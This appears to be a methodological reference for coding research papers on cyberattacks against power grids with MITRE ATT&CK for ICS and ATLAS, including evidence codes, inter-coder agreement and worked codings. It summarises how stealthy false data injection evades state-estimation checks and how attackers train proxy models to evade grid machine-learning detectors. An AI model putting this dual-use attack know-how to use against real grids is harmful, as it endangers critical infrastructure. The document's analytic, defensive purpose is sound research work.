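The operator sees a false flow of 62 MW only if both false readings reach the state estimator in the same cycle. The attacker therefore has to enter the operational network, then find and control a machine that handles both readings, such as a shared RTU or the control server. The attacker also needs a copy of H that matches the operator's for that day.

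The coder then gives each capability a kill-chain step, a tactic and, if the paper has enough detail to identify one, a technique. CISA publishes a guide to ATT&CK mapping and a companion tool called Decider. Limmer's *Helping Cyber Defenders "Decide" to Use MITRE ATT&CK* explains that the tool's questions about the attacker's activity lead the user to a tactic, technique or sub-technique. It also helps to start from the activity when coding academic papers, because the name that researchers give an attack may not match any ATT&CK entry.

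| Capability | Kill-chain step | Tactic and technique (ATT&CK v19) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the operational network | Stage 1: delivery, exploit | Initial Access; no technique identifiable | Assumed, unstated |
| Find and take over a machine that handles both readings | Stage 1: Act | Discovery, Lateral Movement; no technique identifiable | Assumed, unstated |
| Obtain the current H | Stage 1: Act | Collection; no technique identifiable | Assumed, stated |
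| Calculate Hc | Stage 2: develop | Resource Development (Enterprise); no technique | Simulated |
| Test the attack before using it | Stage 2: test | None | Assumed, unstated |
| Replace both readings in one cycle | Stage 2: execute | Impair Process Control: Reporting Message (T1692.002) | Assumed, stated |
| Move the estimate without an alarm | Stage 2: execute | Impact: Manipulation of View (T0832) | Simulated |

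The fifth row is correct even though the whole paper is a simulation, because the researchers tested the attack on their own model of the grid, not on an attacker's copy of a real grid.

Codes from published mappings need checking before reuse. *Cyber-attack TTP analysis for EPES systems* (Lekidis, 2023) uses a simplified set of ten tactics that includes Credential Access but not Collection, which leaves no obvious tactic for coding the theft of H.

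### The six evidence codes

For each capability, the coder asks whether the attack needs it and, if so, what the researchers did to show that the attacker could have it.

| Code | Test |
|---|---|
| Demonstrated on equipment | The researchers carried out the step on physical equipment, in a laboratory or a working installation. |
| Simulated | The researchers carried out the step itself in software, and not just its consequences. |
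| Argued | The researchers give a reason or a source for this particular step. |
| Assumed | The attack needs the step, but the researchers neither carry it out nor argue for it. |
| Not needed | The attack works without the step, and the coder can explain why from the target or the method. |
| Unclear | The paper has too little information to choose between two or more codes. |

In a power plant belonging to Greece's Public Power Corporation, Lekidis demonstrated remote commands on smart meters and on the programmable logic controllers that operate a generator. A paper can demonstrate commands on real equipment but only assume that an attacker could gain access. Lekidis worked for the company, so a coder should check which steps began with access that an outsider wouldn't have.

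Simulated steps are easy to confuse with assumed ones. *Comprehensively Analyzing the Impact of Cyberattacks on Power Grids* (2023) criticises the developers of DSSnet, a simulator that combines a communication network with a power grid, for simulating only the potential effects of attacks instead of carrying out the attacks. The invented paper has the same limitation, because its program overwrites two numbers in the list of readings z. This shows what false readings do to the estimate, but not that anyone could replace the messages. A simulation that included the network traffic could show both.

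A coder should also note whether the researchers simulated the grid with a different model from the one they used to design the attack. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* found only six studies that used different models for analysis and simulation. All six did at least part of their analysis with the simpler DC model and ran their simulations with the nonlinear AC model, which is a harder test of the attack.

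*AI-based Attacker Models for Enhancing Multi-Stage Cyberattack Simulations in Smart Grids* (2024) compared attacks in a virtual grid with attacks in a physical laboratory and found that the simulation reproduced their impacts well, but the virtual data contained less noise. This could matter for stealthy false data injection, because the operator sets the alarm threshold according to the expected noise. The codes for simulations and physical laboratory tests should therefore stay separate.

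An argument can be much weaker than a demonstration. In *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids* (2021), the attacker has compromised smart meters in one area, can use them to disconnect part of the load there, and can read power flows on some of the lines to a neighbouring area. The paper justifies these capabilities by citing the attack on Ukraine's grid. For the meters, it also cites research showing that an attacker could hack one if they knew its ID, password, protocol and software.

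Both capabilities count as argued, but the Ukrainian example has little to do with hacking meters. It fits reading line flows better, because the 2015 attackers worked from operators' workstations, where they could plausibly have read them. The problem with the meter research is that it replaces one requirement with several others. The coder should add the ID and the password to the list of requirements and look for evidence on each.

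Researchers sometimes justify an attack step by pointing out that a device has known vulnerabilities. Sande-Ríos and colleagues examined 203 known vulnerabilities in 50 products and found that 53 allowed eavesdropping and 47 allowed command injection, but only 12 gave the attacker access. A cited vulnerability therefore supports only the steps it allows.

Xu and colleagues state their assumptions, whereas many papers never mention how the attacker got in. Both cases get the same code, but the coder should note whether the assumptions are stated, because stating them at least lets readers see what the result depends on.

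In 2016, the Israeli government reported severe cyberattacks on the country's electricity authority, and officials switched off parts of the grid in response. The security company Dragos later described the incident as ransomware that had infected an employee's computer and caused no major outage. Sande-Ríos and colleagues decided that they had too little information to model the attacker. A paper poses the same problem if its attacker "has access to the measurements" and nothing indicates whether this means reading them or changing them.

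### Why "assumed" and "not needed" are different

A step may be missing from a paper because the researchers skipped it or because the attack doesn't require it. Sande-Ríos and colleagues describe a "fraudulent user", a customer who tampers with their smart meter to lower their electricity bill. They give this attacker no lateral movement and no persistence. The attacker doesn't need lateral movement because they already have physical access to the meter. It is less clear that they don't need persistence, since the meter must presumably keep under-reporting for months without anyone noticing.

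Mixing up the two codes distorts any statistic based on them. Suppose that, of 20 papers, eight demonstrate, simulate or argue for lateral movement, four assume it and eight don't need it. A coder who combines the last two groups will report that 60% of the papers skip the step. But only 12 papers describe attacks that need it, and four of those, or 33%, skip it. If the coder instead marks every missing step as not needed, the rate falls to 0%.

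The second mistake is easy to make when the threat model places the attacker inside the operational network from the start. This assumption only changes where the paper begins and doesn't show that the attacker doesn't need to break in. "Not needed" requires a reason, such as equipment exposed to the internet or an employee who already has access. Lekidis gives the first reason when he writes that the intrusion phase may become obsolete as more grid devices are exposed to the internet.

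The reason a stage is not needed is a condition of the attack, so it gets its own row and evidence code. If the researchers assume that an RTU is exposed to the internet, the coder marks breaking into the office network as "not needed" and the exposure as "assumed". Without the extra row, a coder could make an unrealistic attack look complete by imagining a helpful insider.

### Two coders and Cohen's kappa

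Many of these decisions require judgement, so two people should code the same papers independently. They first list the capabilities separately, then merge their lists, because they cannot compare codes for a capability that only one of them listed. Each then codes the merged list alone.

The percentage of matching codes exaggerates how well the coders agree, because some matches would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

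κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each code. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

The next table uses invented numbers for two coders who each coded the same 100 capabilities. The rows show coder A's choices, the columns show coder B's, and the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the matches.

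| A's code | B: Demonstrated | B: Simulated | B: Argued | B: Assumed | B: Not needed | B: Unclear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Simulated | 1 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Argued | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Assumed | 0 | 2 | 3 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| Not needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 5 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

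The diagonal adds up to 75, so pₒ is 0.75. To find pₑ, multiply the two coders' shares for each code and add the results. Both used "assumed" for 40% of the items, for example, which contributes 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. In total:

pₑ = 0.05² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.40² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.255

κ = (0.75 − 0.255) / (1 − 0.255) ≈ 0.66

By a common convention this is "substantial" agreement, but the coders often disagreed about "not needed". At least one coder chose it for 15 items, and both chose it for only five of those. Seven of the 25 disagreements were between "not needed" and "assumed", more than between any other two codes. The coders should rewrite the test for "not needed" and code again before they publish anything that depends on that code.

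Kappa can also be low when the coders agree on most items. Suppose each coder marks 90 of 100 items as assumed and 10 as argued, and they agree on 85 of the assumed items and 5 of the argued ones. They match on 90% of the items, but pₑ is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. This could easily happen with Stage 1 steps if most papers assume them. Coders should therefore publish the full table along with kappa, and calculate both before they discuss their disagreements.

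High agreement doesn't prove the codes are right, since two coders may share the same misunderstanding. It helps if one knows power systems and the other knows intrusions.

### Common errors

The most common shortcut is to code an attack's effect without coding how the attacker gained access. A coder might read that an attack misleads the operator and record only Manipulation of View. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020) places that technique under the tactic Impact, so the code records what happened to the operator's view but not how the attacker reached it. Adding Adversary-in-the-Middle, the interception and alteration of network traffic, still leaves the access unexplained, because MITRE defines it as a technique for attackers who already have privileged network access. The coder should trace every effect back to a means of access, even if the only evidence code for it is "assumed".

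Another error is to assign an ATT&CK technique to a mathematical step. The attacker calculates Hc, or searches for a disturbance that fools a detector, on their own computer, and no technique describes these calculations. Modify Parameter doesn't fit because it refers to changing a setting on control equipment. It is better to leave the technique blank and describe the calculation in words. Many of these calculations require knowledge of a trained model, and that knowledge needs its own codes.

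Applying a label too broadly causes problems outside mathematics too. In their account of the 2015 attack on Ukraine, Sande-Ríos and colleagues tag the infected emails to employees as false data injection, and they tag phishing emails in ransomware attacks the same way. An email with a false pretext contains false data in a sense, but anyone who counted these tags would conclude that false data injection is common in real attacks, even though the attackers falsified no grid measurements in this step.

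Technique counts are unreliable even if every label is correct. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) finds 31 unique techniques in 33 steps of the 2016 attack on Ukraine's grid, but its summary table gives 33 techniques, and the headings for the steps contain only 30 different identifiers. The count of 31 probably includes Valid Accounts twice, because the attackers used it for two tactics. A coder who used ATT&CK v19 and ignored sub-techniques would count 29, because blocking command messages and blocking reporting messages now belong to the same technique.

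Counting techniques also treats easy and difficult ones as equal. Internet Accessible Device requires no exploit, by MITRE's definition, but it counts as much as a stealthy false data injection. A paper with three techniques may therefore describe a harder attack than one with ten. Assante and Lee's difficulty scale is a better guide, but still a rough one.

Finally, if a paper never mentions a step the attack needs, such as how the attacker enters the network, the coder should write "assumed, unstated". Coders sometimes misread the omission as a claim that the step is easy or that the attack works without it. The researchers may have considered the step outside the scope of their work, which is reasonable in a paper about the mathematics of state estimation. The coder should criticize the omission only when the paper's conclusions depend on the missing step, for example when it claims that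 the attack is a practical threat to grids today.

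## How to code the steps that target a machine-learning model

To reliably fool a trained model, an attacker who can rewrite meter readings also needs knowledge of the model or a good imitation of it, data for building the imitation, a way to see how the model responds, and control over enough of its inputs when it runs. ATT&CK for ICS has no techniques for building an imitation model or searching for inputs that fool a model. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes these techniques, so a coder needs both frameworks.

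### What the attacker needs beyond network access

A label such as "grey-box" covers only what the attacker knows, so a coder should record the knowledge and the capabilities an attack requires separately. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy, also lists them separately.

Where the attacker would find each item depends on where the model runs. A false-data detector most likely runs in the control centre, because it has to check readings at about the same time as the state estimator uses them. A stability model probably runs there too, because it needs fresh measurements from across the grid. A forecaster can work with slower data, so the operator may run it on the office network or in the cloud, or buy finished forecasts from a supplier. A small detector could also run on a device in a substation. These locations are inferred from each model's inputs and required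 speed, so a coder should prefer any location that the paper or the operator states.

| What the attacker needs | Where it could be | Tactics that come first |
|---|---|---|
| The model, or knowledge of its design | Control centre server, substation device, machine used for training, cloud storage, forecast supplier | Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Discovery; none if the design is public |
| Data for training a substitute | Historian, its copy in the demilitarized zone, supplier's archive, public demand and weather records | Initial Access and Discovery; none if the data are public |
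| The model's outputs | Alarm screens and logs in the control centre, substation device, cloud query interface, published forecasts | Initial Access and Lateral Movement; Credential Access for a stolen cloud account; none for published forecasts |
| Control of enough inputs at the right time | RTUs and control server for a detector or stability model; weather or market feeds for a forecaster | Initial Access, Lateral Movement and usually Persistence |

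Some information about a model is public. ERCOT, for example, publishes the types of model behind its forecasts, and reading about them is reconnaissance that requires no intrusion. To get the trained parameters, the attacker has to copy them from a machine that holds the model.

Data can be easier to reach than the model. If a company keeps a copy of its historian in the demilitarized zone, an attacker on the office network can get training data for a substitute detector without entering the control centre. Past readings are less useful for imitating a stability model, because grids are rarely close to collapse. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), whose *QSTAformer* model predicts whether voltages will stay acceptable after a disturbance, generated artificial examples because rare and borderline cases are often underrepresented in the data. Energinet's model was trained on simulations. To imitate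 such a model, an attacker may therefore need the operator's simulation model of the grid more than its archive of past readings.

A detector outputs alarms, which appear inside the control centre. But grid operators often publish demand forecasts, so an attacker can watch a forecaster's output without entering any network. Watching forecasts isn't the same as querying the model, because the attacker can't choose the inputs.

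The attacker must control the inputs when the model uses them. A detector may examine every new set of readings, while ERCOT's forecasts update hourly. Short-term voltage stability concerns only the first seconds after a disturbance, so an attacker targeting a model that assesses it must be in place beforehand and either wait for a disturbance or cause one.

An attacker can sometimes change a model's input data without accessing a network. The owner of a large flexible load could switch it on and off to distort the demand history that a forecasting model uses, even though every reading would be accurate. The coder would mark entry into the operational network as "not needed" and add a row for control over enough load to distort the history.

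### What ATLAS records

ATLAS has the same layout as ATT&CK. Its July 2026 release (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in the Enterprise matrix. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are unique to ATLAS, according to the training company CyberDefenders (*What Is MITRE ATLAS?*).

AI Model Access covers any level of access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to access to the physical environment where its data originate. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training substitute models, poisoning the target model and crafting adversarial inputs. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this offline, which makes that work difficult to prevent.

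ATLAS calls a substitute a proxy model. According to MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*, an attacker can train one on representative data, replicate the target through its query interface or use an available pre-trained model. A coder should record these methods separately because they require different access. In *Train Proxy via Replication*, the attacker repeatedly queries the target and uses its outputs as training labels. *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* requires only data or models that resemble the target's.

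In MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer*, the attacker searches for inputs that fool the substitute model and then uses them on the target. *Verify Attack* covers testing the attack beforehand, either through the target's query interface or on an offline copy. This partly fills a gap in the crosswalk, since neither ATT&CK matrix has a tactic for testing, but it applies only to the model. To check whether the altered readings also pass the residual test, an attacker needs an accurate matrix H, and ATLAS has no entry for that.

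MITRE gives each ATLAS technique a maturity level. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. These levels refer to AI systems in general. Acquire Public AI Artifacts, the gathering of published models and data, is "realized", but a grid paper that merely assumes this step is still coded "assumed". ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research, whereas ATT&CK mostly records what attackers have done, so totals from the two are not comparable.

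MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). Newer releases than July's have therefore probably appeared, so a coder should record the version used. Much of ATLAS's recent growth concerns language models and AI agents, but most of the grid models in the attack literature belong to the category ATLAS labels Predictive AI.

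### Joining ATLAS and ATT&CK without counting a step twice

MITRE links the 14 shared tactics to the Enterprise matrix but not to the ICS matrix. Software that compares identifiers therefore won't match Collection in ATLAS with Collection in ATT&CK for ICS, even though both can describe the same theft. The links to Enterprise aren't always one-to-one either, because MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics in the Enterprise matrix in April 2026, while ATLAS still has one.

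Some techniques also overlap between ATLAS and the Enterprise matrix. For example, searching a grid company's published research for details of its models is AML.T0000 in ATLAS and T1596 in the Enterprise matrix. Both codes describe the same action by the attacker, and MITRE links the two entries.

In this reference, each capability gets one row and one counted code. The code comes from the ICS matrix if the attacker acts on control equipment or control software, and from the Enterprise matrix if the attacker acts on an ordinary computer. The coder uses ATLAS for steps that neither matrix covers, which are mostly steps against the model itself. A second code can go in a note, but it doesn't add to the total.

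Suppose the invented paper on the three-bus grid adds a false-data detector. The attacker copies a year of readings, trains a substitute detector on them and looks for a vector c that the substitute classifies as genuine. The coding keeps its seven earlier rows and gains six for the detector.

| Added capability | Kill-chain step | Counted code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn which readings the detector uses | Stage 1: Act | ICS: Collection; no technique identifiable | Assumed, unstated |
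| Copy a year of past readings | Stage 1: Act | ICS: Collection, Data from Information Repositories | Assumed, stated |
| Train a substitute | Stage 2: develop | ATLAS: AI Attack Staging, Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts (AML.T0005.000) | Simulated |
| Find a c that fools the substitute | Stage 2: develop | ATLAS: AI Attack Staging, Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | Simulated |
| Test the result on the detector before using it | Stage 2: test | ATLAS: AI Attack Staging, Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Assumed, unstated |
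| Get the altered readings past the detector | Stage 2: execute | ATLAS: Defense Evasion, Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) | Simulated |

Using only ATT&CK for ICS would leave the last four rows without a technique. Coding the whole paper separately in each catalogue and adding the totals would count both the theft of the readings and the entry into the network twice.

In the fifth row, as in the earlier coding, the researchers' evaluation doesn't count as the attacker's test. If the attack can work without a test, the coder may choose "not needed" and give the reason.

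The last row omits Spoof Reporting Message, although MITRE also places it under the ICS tactic Evasion, because the earlier coding already counts the sending of the false readings. This row records only whether they got past the detector.

The coder should also record the tactic, because MITRE lists Evade AI Model under Defense Evasion in one case study, Initial Access in another and Impact in a third. Defense Evasion suits an attack on a detector, while Impact is closer for an attack on a forecaster. MITRE defines the technique as preventing a model from correctly identifying the contents of data. A forecaster doesn't identify anything, so the coder should note that the technique only loosely fits an attack on one.

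Poisoning can be counted twice within ATLAS, because MITRE mentions it under both AI Attack Staging and Persistence. If the attacker changes the historian's records once, the change counts as one step.

### How much access is realistic

Li and colleagues test their voltage model against only white-box and grey-box attacks. They exclude black-box attacks, which they consider a limited threat in power systems because such attacks need many queries, yield little insight into the model and are easier to detect. Not all researchers agree, and Li and colleagues cite work by Ren and colleagues on both white-box and black-box attacks.

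Other critics think that assuming white-box access or repeated queries gives the attacker too much. One ATLAS case study cites *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a paper on the gap between research and practice. Calculating exact gradients, as the fast gradient sign method does, requires the model's parameters.

The objection to queries is convincing for a detector in a control centre. The attacker needs Initial Access, Lateral Movement and Persistence, then has to write altered readings and see the detector's response many times. At an illustrative rate of one query a minute, 1,000 queries would take almost 17 hours, during which the state of the grid would change. The search for readings that evade the detector also starts from readings it catches, so early attempts would set off alarms.

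But the grey-box attacker whom Li and colleagues do consider has much the same problem. This attacker knows the type of input data and the model's output probabilities, and uses those probabilities to improve the altered input step by step. On a live grid, the model assesses a period of only seconds, which leaves little time for repeated attempts, so the attacker would have to practise on an offline copy or a substitute. A complete copy amounts to white-box access, which ATLAS calls Full AI Model Access.

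An attacker who trains a substitute model on gathered data doesn't need to query the target model. The attack can still be black-box, but Li and colleagues' reason for excluding black-box attacks doesn't apply to it. The attacker needs enough access to collect the readings, or no access if suitable data are public. This method is less reliable, though, because inputs that fool one grid detector often fail on another.

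White-box access to a detector in a control centre requires a deep intrusion, because the attacker has to find the machine that holds the model and copy the file. An attacker who can do that may also be able to send commands to breakers, in which case attacking the model would be a roundabout approach. The copy also becomes less useful when the operator retrains the model.

Stealing a model from a supplier or a cloud service could be easier. In another of ATLAS's case studies, researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private container registries, which store packaged software, exposed on the internet. Without needing a password, they downloaded over 20,000 packages, which contained 1,453 different AI models. About 70% of the registries also let anyone overwrite their contents, so an attacker could have replaced a model with an altered one.

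Under the evidence codes used here, the downloading is demonstrated on real systems, but the replacement is only argued, because MITRE describes it as something an attacker could do. MITRE mentions uses for these models such as recognising faces and objects and processing text, but not running a grid, so the case makes a leak from a grid supplier plausible without showing that one has happened.

An attacker may need only partial knowledge of a model to evade it. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky attacked one of its own malware detectors, knowing which features of a file the model examined but not its parameters, and most of their modified files escaped detection. Software on the user's computer extracts those features, so an outside attacker could study the extraction on their own machine. Someone attacking a grid detector would probably have to learn the equivalent from inside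 the grid company.

The clearest evidence of what real attackers do comes from phishing. In 2022, a commercial system that uses image classifiers to detect fake login pages recorded some whose brand logos the attackers had altered by hand, for example by blurring or cropping them. The altered logos evaded the classifier that compares brands, but other parts of the system still flagged the pages.

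This supports the view that attackers prefer simple tricks to gradient-based methods, but it doesn't show that simple tricks would work on grid models. A blurred logo is still recognisable, whereas a crude change to one meter reading can trigger the residual test.

How realistic an attacker is depends heavily on where the model runs. For a detector in a control centre, training a substitute model on stolen readings takes the fewest steps, and live queries are the hardest to justify. For a forecasting model in the cloud, repeated queries are plausible if the supplier sells access, because the attacker could open an account. ATLAS lists access through a product that uses the model as AI-Enabled Product or Service.

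### Attacks on record

None of the 41 case studies numbered AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0040 in the July 2026 release of ATLAS targets a grid operator. MITRE classes 30 of them as exercises and 11 as incidents. The incidents include fraud against facial recognition systems, malicious models on a public website and the altered logos.

This result covers most but not all of ATLAS, since CyberDefenders counted 57 case studies in the May release. It also doesn't cover other collections, such as the AI Incident Database, which several ATLAS entries cite. Claiming that no attack on a grid operator's model is on record would require searching those too.

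An investigator who found an attack on a machine-learning model could not describe it fully in ATT&CK for ICS. MITRE added AI-focused techniques to ATT&CK in October 2026, but only to the Enterprise matrix. The new ICS techniques concern the execution and command-and-control tactics.

The lack of a recorded attack is weak evidence that none has occurred. Few grid models have a clear record of operational use, so attackers have had few targets. Attacks on models can also be hard to notice. The altered logos were discovered because the detection system had kept logs. An operator that keeps no record of its forecaster's inputs might blame bad weather data for errors caused by an attack.

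## Three attack papers coded in full

In the first paper, the attacker has full knowledge of the grid. In the second, the attacker has a local view and the past outputs of a trained model. The third simulates part of the break-in. The codes are this reference's own, not the researchers'. Each table has at least one row per phase of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, and more where a phase needs several capabilities. As in the earlier examples, framework entries come from ATT&CK v19 and the July 2026 release of ATLAS.

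### False readings from a known grid

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that adding errors of the form Hc to the meter readings leaves the residual unchanged. They then asked how many meters two kinds of attacker would need to control. One can reach only certain meters, perhaps because the others have better physical protection. The other can reach any meter but has the resources to compromise only a limited number.

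Either attacker may accept any error in the estimate, which Liu and colleagues call a random attack, or want a particular error in particular state variables. In the strictest version, the attacker must leave all other state variables unchanged, in case the operator can check them another way.

They proved that the first attacker can carry out a random attack with any m − n + 1 meters, where m is the number of readings and n the number of unknowns. On the three-bus grid, any two meters are enough. The table gives the formula's result for their five test systems, which are standard example grids from the engineering association IEEE. It also gives the smallest attack they found for an attacker who can choose the meters.

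| Test system | Unknowns | Meters | Number that always suffices | Smallest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

Controlling around three-quarters of all meters guarantees that an attack is possible, but an attacker with fewer may still succeed. When Liu and colleagues picked 30% of the meters at random, a random attack was possible about 60% of the time on the 300-bus system and 10% of the time on the 118-bus system. Inserting a chosen error was harder, and the chance of success exceeded 60% on both systems once the attacker had more than 70% of the meters.

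The number is four because the sparsest column of H has four non-zero entries. The meter totals are consistent with one meter at each bus and one at each end of every line. A bus with a single line therefore affects four readings: the power injected at that bus and at its neighbour, and the flow at both ends of the line. Those four meters are at only two buses, so an attacker who controls the equipment that forwards readings from both may not have to compromise each meter separately.

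To change one chosen state variable without disturbing the others, an attacker needed a median of at most 10 meters on every system. In the worst cases, the attacker needed fewer than 35 on the 118-bus system and fewer than 40 on the 300-bus system. The false values in these tests were 100 times the real estimates. Error size doesn't affect how many meters the attacker needs, but an operator would probably notice errors that large.

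Liu and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge and access are hard to get. Power companies usually keep the grid's configuration secret, but the researchers suggest that an attacker could use satellite photos, social engineering or POWERmap, a mapping system that covers North American power plants, major substations and high-voltage lines. As evidence that people can alter meters, they cite an online video about tampering with household electricity meters. They describe no route into a substation or control centre, and argue only that it would be dangerous to assume nobody could find one.

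One table serves for both attackers, because they differ only in which meters they can use.

| Phase | Capability needed | Framework entry | Evidence | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Learn the grid's layout and line data | Enterprise: Reconnaissance | Argued | Section 3.4: POWERmap, satellite photos, social engineering |
| Preparation | Have a login, tool or infected file for getting in | Enterprise: Resource Development | Assumed, unstated | None |
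| Intrusion | Reach a meter or a machine that carries its readings | ICS: Initial Access; no technique identifiable | Assumed, stated | Section 3.4: "non-trivial", no route |
| Management and enablement | Send instructions to the compromised devices | ICS: Command and Control | Assumed, unstated | None |
| Act | Take over every meter the attack needs | ICS: Lateral Movement; no technique identifiable | Assumed, stated | Section 3: access to k specific meters, or to any k |
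| Act | Obtain the H currently in use | ICS: Collection; no technique identifiable | Assumed, stated | Section 3: access to H as a premise |
| Attack development | Calculate false readings that change only those meters | Enterprise: Resource Development; no technique | Simulated | Section 4: results for five test systems |
| Validation | Test the attack before using it | None | Assumed, unstated | None |
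| ICS attack | Alter the readings | ICS: Impair Process Control, Reporting Message (T1692.002) | Argued | Section 1: video on household meters |
| ICS attack | Move the estimate without an alarm | ICS: Impact, Manipulation of View (T0832) | Simulated | Theorem 1 and Section 4 |

A second coder could reasonably change several of these codes, most importantly the one for the current H. In 2009, Liu and colleagues described H as generally constant. A coder who accepts this could treat POWERmap as an argument for the current H too, and change "assumed" to "argued".

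In a longer, more cautious version with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) no longer call H constant. They acknowledge that it changes often and that normally only control centres have the current H. Their introduction leaves out POWERmap and adds that experienced operators may notice anomalies caused by the attack. These changes support separate rows for the general layout and the current H.

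The code for altering the readings is lenient because it relies on a video about household meters, which is weak evidence about equipment inside a substation. A stricter coder would choose "assumed".

The attacker may not need two of the other capabilities. The amounts to add, Hc, don't depend on the live readings, so a coder could argue that the compromised devices need no further instructions. The argument for skipping testing is weaker, because Theorem 1's guarantee that the attack passes the residual test holds only if the attacker's H matches the operator's, which a test would check.

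The evidence codes don't fit the last row well. The claim that no alarm sounds rests on the proof, while the experiments cover only meter counts and computing time. A coder could therefore choose "argued", but that would put a proof in the same category as a suggestion about satellite photos. Within the DC model, the proof is stronger evidence than any number of simulations, so the coder should mention it in a note whichever code they choose.

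### A trained detector and its past outputs

*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a trained model that identifies which transmission lines an attacker has damaged. In the same monitoring cycle, the attacker disconnects lines in one area or changes their electrical properties, blocks the area's measurements from reaching the control centre, and falsifies a few readings from neighbouring buses. The false readings are meant to make the detector miss damaged lines and flag healthy ones.

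The attacker trains a substitute for the detector on past measurements from the area and its neighbours, paired with the scores the detector gave each line at the time. They don't know how the detector works and never query it. The difficulty is that the attacker only sees data from inside the blocked area, while the detector only receives data from outside it.

Ren and colleagues deal with this by training a second model to predict the remaining gap between the substitute's scores and the detector's. This cut the mean squared error by about two-thirds. The corrected substitute matched the detector's line-damage classifications 88% of the time on the 30-bus system and 89% on the 118-bus system. A reinforcement-learning program then picks which readings to falsify, and a gradient search sets how much to change each one.

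The main experiment allowed changes to at most nine readings, each by no more than 25% of its value (with a tiny fixed allowance for readings near zero). The detector combined three trained models.

| Result | 30-bus system | 118-bus system |
|---|---|---|
| Buses and lines in the attacked area | 8 and 8 | 20 and 24 |
| Test cases, out of 1,000, in which the detector at first found every damaged line | 258 | 408 |
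| Share of those cases in which it then missed at least one | 74.03% | 46.32% |
| Same share with random changes to readings | 24.42% | 25.25% |
| Same share for the better of two methods that query the detector | 70.54% | 41.42% |
| Healthy lines wrongly flagged, before and after the attack | 5% and 50% | 30% and 42% |
| Average number of readings changed | 7.0 | 8.8 |

The success rates cover only the cases in which the detector initially found every damaged line, which were 26% and 41% of the total. In the rest, it missed at least one line before anyone falsified a reading. Random changes were enough to make it miss a line in about a quarter of the cases covered. On the 118-bus system, a simpler gradient search on a substitute model had a success rate of 44.36%, nearly as high as the full method's. The attack is still effective, especially on the smaller system, where it mostly created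 false alarms.

On the 30-bus system, the new attack gained little from changing more than nine readings, and both methods that query the detector did more damage than the new attack once the limit on changed readings rose to 12. On the 118-bus system, the new attack did more damage than both methods at every limit up to 15.

Ren and colleagues describe their setting as practical because the attacker needs no queries. They write that the attacker obtains the detector's outputs by eavesdropping on communication channels. Eavesdropping could plausibly capture the measurements, which travel from substations to the control centre. But the detector runs in the control centre, so its scores cross a network only if another machine uses them. The attacker therefore probably needs a listening point inside the control centre as well as access to the channels from the targeted area.

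The attacker needs the detector's numerical confidence for each line, not just its alarms, because the second model learns from the size of the gap between scores. Ren and colleagues therefore suggest encrypting the confidence scores or making them less precise as a defence.

The contents of the records are an even bigger problem. The researchers generated 60,000 samples for each system and used 80% for training. As they describe the data, the target area's measurements are blocked and a randomly chosen set of lines is damaged in every sample. An attacker listening to a real control centre would mostly record normal days, with the lines intact and the measurements arriving. To collect similar records, the attacker would have to wait for, or cause, thousands of such disruptions in the same area. The experiments don't show whether a substitute trained on normal days would work.

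| Phase | Capability needed | Framework entry | Evidence | Supporting passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Learn the area's layout and line data | Enterprise: Reconnaissance | Assumed, stated | Section 3.2: prior knowledge of the area |
| Preparation | Have a login, tool or infected file for getting in | Enterprise: Resource Development | Assumed, unstated | None |
| Intrusion | Get onto the communication channels | ICS: Initial Access; no technique identifiable | Assumed, unstated | None |
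| Management and enablement | Receive data from the listening points while the record builds up | ICS: Command and Control | Assumed, unstated | None |
| Act | Record the area's measurements | ICS: Discovery, Network Sniffing | Assumed, stated | Section 4.1: past local samples |
| Act | Record the detector's score for each line | ICS: Discovery, Network Sniffing | Assumed, stated | Section 3.2: eavesdropping |
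| Attack development | Train the substitute and its correction | ATLAS: AI Attack Staging, Create Proxy AI Model (AML.T0005) | Simulated | Section 5.4: comparison of scores |
| Attack development | Choose the readings and the amounts | ATLAS: AI Attack Staging, Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | Simulated | Sections 4.3 and 5.4 |
| Validation | Test the attack before using it | ATLAS: AI Attack Staging, Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Unclear | Section 5.2: choice of policy by "validation performance" |
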